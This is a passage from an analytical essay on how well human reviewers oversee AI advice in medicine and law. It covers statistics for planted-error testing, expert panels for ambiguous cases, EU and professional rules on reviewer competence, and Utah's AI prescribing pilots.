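*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes DEFT-AI as requiring trainees to state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. That would be a stricter version, since a supervisor can also have the conversation after the trainee has seen the AI's reasoning. Either way, the supervisor hears the junior's reasoning, which a polished AI-assisted note can hide. The University of California, San Francisco, where one of the method's authors works, already offers *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* as a teaching resource. But there seems to be no trial showing that juniors supervised this way catch more errors. The method also needs a senior who knows about the iron staining and has ten minutes to talk.

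### How much 20 planted errors can show

Suppose a hospital plants errors in 20 of 200 AI recommendations, and a junior doctor reviewing them catches eight of the errors. The catch rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 20% to 60%.

That interval is too wide for most decisions about one person. A colleague who caught 12 of the 20 would look much better, but the difference could easily be luck. To narrow the interval to ten points either way, the hospital would need about 92 seeded errors, or more than 900 cases at the same seeding rate. It could collect them over a year of ordinary work, though the junior might improve in the meantime. It could also combine the results of 30 juniors, which would help it assess the training programme but would be of little use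 for assessing any one junior.

The hospital also has to check the other 180 recommendations, which were correct. If the junior changed nine of those to a wrong answer, the wrongful override rate is 5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Even if the junior replaced all eight caught errors with the right answer, 179 final answers would be correct, one fewer than with no review. With a true catch rate of 60%, 183 would be correct, so after 200 cases the hospital still wouldn't know whether this reviewer was helping.

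Referrals should be counted separately, because a junior who refers four difficult cases to a senior is doing the job well, while one who refers 100 will catch plenty of errors but exhaust the senior. Someone should also check the nine "wrongful" overrides closely, because the AI may have made mistakes that nobody planted.

### Scoring cases that have no answer key

This arithmetic works only if the hospital knows which outputs are wrong. In an ambiguous case, one expert's answer isn't a good enough standard, because a reviewer could lose marks for agreeing with a different expert. The hospital could ask a panel of specialists to judge each case without seeing the AI's advice or one another's answers. It would record which decisions they found acceptable and which facts they thought any good answer had to address.

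A hypothetical panel of ten specialists considers the 80-year-old's case. Seven would withhold the blood thinner, two would consider the device that seals off part of the heart, and one would want another opinion first. None would restart the drug on the basis of the stroke score, so the hospital can use advice to do so as a seeded error. A reviewer who rejects that advice gets credit for any of the panel's three answers, including asking for another opinion.

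If a patient bled deep in the brain but also has a single tiny old bleed in a lobe, the panel might split five to five on the blood thinner. Neither recommendation would then be an error, but the hospital could still plant false certainty, such as advice that calls the decision straightforward or leaves out the old bleed. A good reviewer would object to that even if they agreed with the recommendation. The hospital's approach would also suit the contract memo, since lawyers on a panel might lean towards different readings but agree that the client should hear about both.

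Raka and colleagues suggest scoring trainees' decisions to accept or override AI against expert consensus. That works when there is a consensus, but forcing one in the second patient's case would hide the disagreement that makes it ambiguous. The Script Concordance Test keeps the disagreement by giving partial credit for answers that only some experts chose. If six experts chose one answer and three chose another, the less popular answer typically earns half a mark. This is fairer than a single answer key, but it still gives less credit to a minority view that may be just as well reasoned.

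A panel can also be wrong, since specialists who trained together may overlook the same thing. For the brain-bleed patients, the hospital would have to bring the panel back whenever new trial results came out.

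## What laws and professional rules ask of reviewers

The main rules on AI require a competent person, some training or a meaningful review, and mostly let employers decide what that means. A hospital that tested its reviewers with deliberately planted errors and specialist panels would be doing much more than these rules require.

| Rule | Must the reviewer have skill of their own? | Must the reviewer understand the tool? |
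|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No | Employers must support learning, but nobody has to reach a set level |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary competence", with no test | Yes |
| EU data-protection guidance | Competence to change the decision, with no test | Not specifically |
| American Bar Association, Opinion 512 | Legal competence, which states test on entry to the profession | Yes, to a reasonable degree |
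| English solicitors' code of conduct | Legal competence, which the regulator tests on entry | Not specifically |

### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants and many of those in medical devices. Article 14 requires the builder of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

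The Act does not define "competence". For a system that advises on blood thinners, it could mean the medical skill to judge the advice or just the ability to operate the software. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties) specifically mentions AI literacy, which suggests knowledge of the tool. But under Article 14, overseers should also be able to reverse the output, so a court might interpret competence as requiring more.

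Courts will not have to decide soon, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. These should have applied from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If a type of system is already on the market by then, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change. A hospital could therefore use an exempt system for years.

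These articles don't cover the lawyer with the contract memo, because the Act classifies legal research systems as high-risk when they assist judges but not when they assist a private law firm.

Article 4 already applies, and to far more organisations, but lawmakers have weakened it. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of it, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). One reason given in the new regulation is the cost to smaller businesses. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations need not provide standardised training, obtain certificates or guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. But it warns that a lack of literacy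 could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

Even the stronger version would not have addressed never-skilling. AI literacy means knowing about AI, so someone can understand why language models invent facts and still not know that iron staining on an MRI matters. The physicians in Qazi's trial had been trained in AI literacy, and bad advice still misled them.

Data-protection law comes closer to requiring a reviewer who can judge the case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each refusal. Europe's data-protection authorities therefore said, in guidance revised in 2018, that human oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token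 gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A reviewer who always follows the AI may therefore not legally count as involved. But the guidance sets no test of competence, and counting overrides is a poor substitute, because a reviewer who often overrules a good system for bad reasons would look more involved than one who rightly agrees with it.

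The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Act amendments. Those changes were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared, so they did not become law with the new AI rules.

### Lawyers' duties

Lawyers already have a duty to be competent at law, so their professional bodies did not have to invent one for AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, or must get help from someone who has it. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, and they may not leave work that calls for professional judgment entirely to an AI system. Managers must set clear policies and make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them, which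 includes training. (The opinion is advisory, and each state adopts its own rules.)

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code holds solicitors accountable for the work they supervise and requires them to supervise it effectively and ensure that the people they manage are competent. In the judgment on the five imaginary cases Forey cited, Sharp and Johnson found that guidance alone was not enough, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make lawyers comply.

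These rules require legal skill, and bar exams test some of it without AI. But a lawyer takes those exams once, near the start of a career. After that, the system relies on supervisors to notice when a junior lacks the skill for a task. A partner with good judgment can do this by asking questions about a memo. The rules help much less if the partner also learned by approving AI drafts, because they make the partner accountable without making the partner better at the work.

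Lawyers' duties to disclose unfavourable law cover only the law they know about. American lawyers must tell the court about directly adverse decisions from the controlling jurisdiction, and English solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant cases. If an AI draft omits the other line of decisions on consequential loss and the reviewer has never heard of it, the reviewer has not broken either duty. They may still have been incompetent, but someone would have to discover the omission and complain. Neither duty applies to a private memo to a client.

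### Doctors and the Utah pilots

American doctors have to pass exams without AI before they can practise independently. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the country's licensing boards, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be ready to give reasons for following one. Giving reasons takes more than approving a recommendation, but a doctor who lacked the skill to judge it could repeat the reasons the AI gave.

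Utah is testing how far a state can go without requiring a doctor's approval. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as Doctronic keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections.

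A second pilot, which began in October, lets an AI start treatment as well as continue it. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photographs of their face, and a system from Nolla Health chooses a cream or another topical treatment, using only treatment plans approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For about 500 more patients, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards, in daily sessions. After that, physicians check a sample of prescriptions each week.

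Both pilots require a licensed physician at the start. The physician's early reviews protect patients and, unlike reviews under the other rules, also produce the evidence for relaxing review later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety at each stage before moving to the next. It lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as one measure to consider.

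A weak reviewer would make that measure look better. Suppose five prescriptions in 100 are wrong and doctors never object to a correct one. A doctor who catches four of the errors agrees with the AI 96% of the time, while a doctor who catches one agrees 99% of the time. The state says it investigates disagreements between the doctor and the AI, but it would also have to investigate some agreements to find the errors the second doctor missed. The same problem affects Nolla's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations.

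A hundred patients is also a small sample. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, even if they would have caught every error. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since a bad choice usually does limited harm and patients check in weekly, but not for a drug that can cause a brain bleed.

### Builders and employers

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and use AI agents should carry more of the burden. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps.) Users can step in effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. Companies often give them only a pause button or an approval prompt. When something goes wrong, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone",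 a person who takes the blame for a failure they could not prevent.

In one example, a system of five agents had to work out which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. No employer can reasonably expect even a skilled reviewer to read a log that long for every small question.

But another of their examples shows why better records are not enough. In a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass. The researchers discovered this by reviewing how the agent had worked, because they knew to average each fly's speed before averaging across the group. A novice with the same record might have seen a tidy calculation and a correct answer.

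Passi and Singh accept this, since they want employers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Their proposal would stop a hospital from blaming a junior doctor for failing at a job the doctor could not have done, but they do not explain where the hospital will find experts if junior doctors no longer develop expertise.

Utah's contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company, Nolla, fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. That gives Nolla a reason to employ good reviewers. Liability works less well in ambiguous cases, though, because a patient who has a stroke after bad advice might have had one after good advice too.

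Doctronic's arrangement leaves the physician more exposed. In the later stages, when the AI decides alone, a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber, according to a comment in Drug Topics (2026). The company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems. This looks very much like a moral crumple zone, because the doctor's name is on a prescription they never saw.

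### Licensing and supervision

Many doctors prefer to keep a licensed person in charge of each decision. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Patients who get refills without that assessment could spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

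The state refused the next day. It pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the AI had to check for side effects, interactions and allergies itself. The first point is true but does not address the objection to the later stages, when physicians would see only a sample. The second concerns the main disagreement, which is whether a licensed person must do the assessment or whether it only has to be done well.

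The case for licensing is that it makes a decision the responsibility of someone who has passed exams, has a supervisor or regulator, and can lose their livelihood. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose. But a licence shows what a doctor could do when they qualified, and two doctors with the same licence may have had very different amounts of practice since.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that rules require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override a system, and require employers to give them regular practice without it, as airlines do for pilots. This is the only proposal here that would directly require unaided skill. The article also claims that many reviewers today could not do the job without AI, but it offers no measurements of reviewers as evidence.

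Such a rule would leave professionals less time for patients and clients, because they would have to spend time practicing without AI. Regulators would also need to test how well people review AI's advice, as well as how well they work unaided. Even the most experienced doctors in the Swedish eardrum experiment did worse with the AI's advice than the AI would have done alone.

### Doing without review of every case

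When an AI system is so accurate that reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, a rule requiring them to review every case makes the results worse and care slower and more expensive. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, the relevant comparison is with having no doctor. N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), did not see the renewal pilot as a major concern.

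Critics worry that these pilots will expand while human oversight decreases. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Nolla's medical adviser already hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring adding birth control.

Checking a sample lets a few good reviewers monitor a system that serves thousands of patients, but it makes each reviewer's skill matter more. Suppose one prescription in 100 contains a serious error and a physician checks 20 a week. Over 12 weeks, a physician who recognises 80% of such errors has about an 85% chance of noticing at least one. A physician who recognises 20% has about a 38% chance, so the faulty system would probably stay in use. Either way, the patients in the sample have already received the drug.

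Sampling works best where reviewers can agree on what counts as an error, as they often can with acne creams. When a brain-bleed patient's signs conflict, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI may not have found an error, so the state could not easily measure the system's accuracy. Without that measurement, nobody can show that review makes the results worse.

Utah keeps ambiguous cases away from the AI. Doctronic's system must pass a case to a physician if it is clinically complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. Nolla sends patients who are not improving to its clinicians, and hopes that dermatologists will spend less time on ordinary acne and more on possible cancers. This is a sensible use of today's specialists, but it would leave humans with mostly difficult cases and give the AI the routine ones on which juniors might have learned.

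The rule works only if the system detects that a case is difficult. An AI that missed the iron staining on the 80-year-old's MRI would have no reason to call a doctor.
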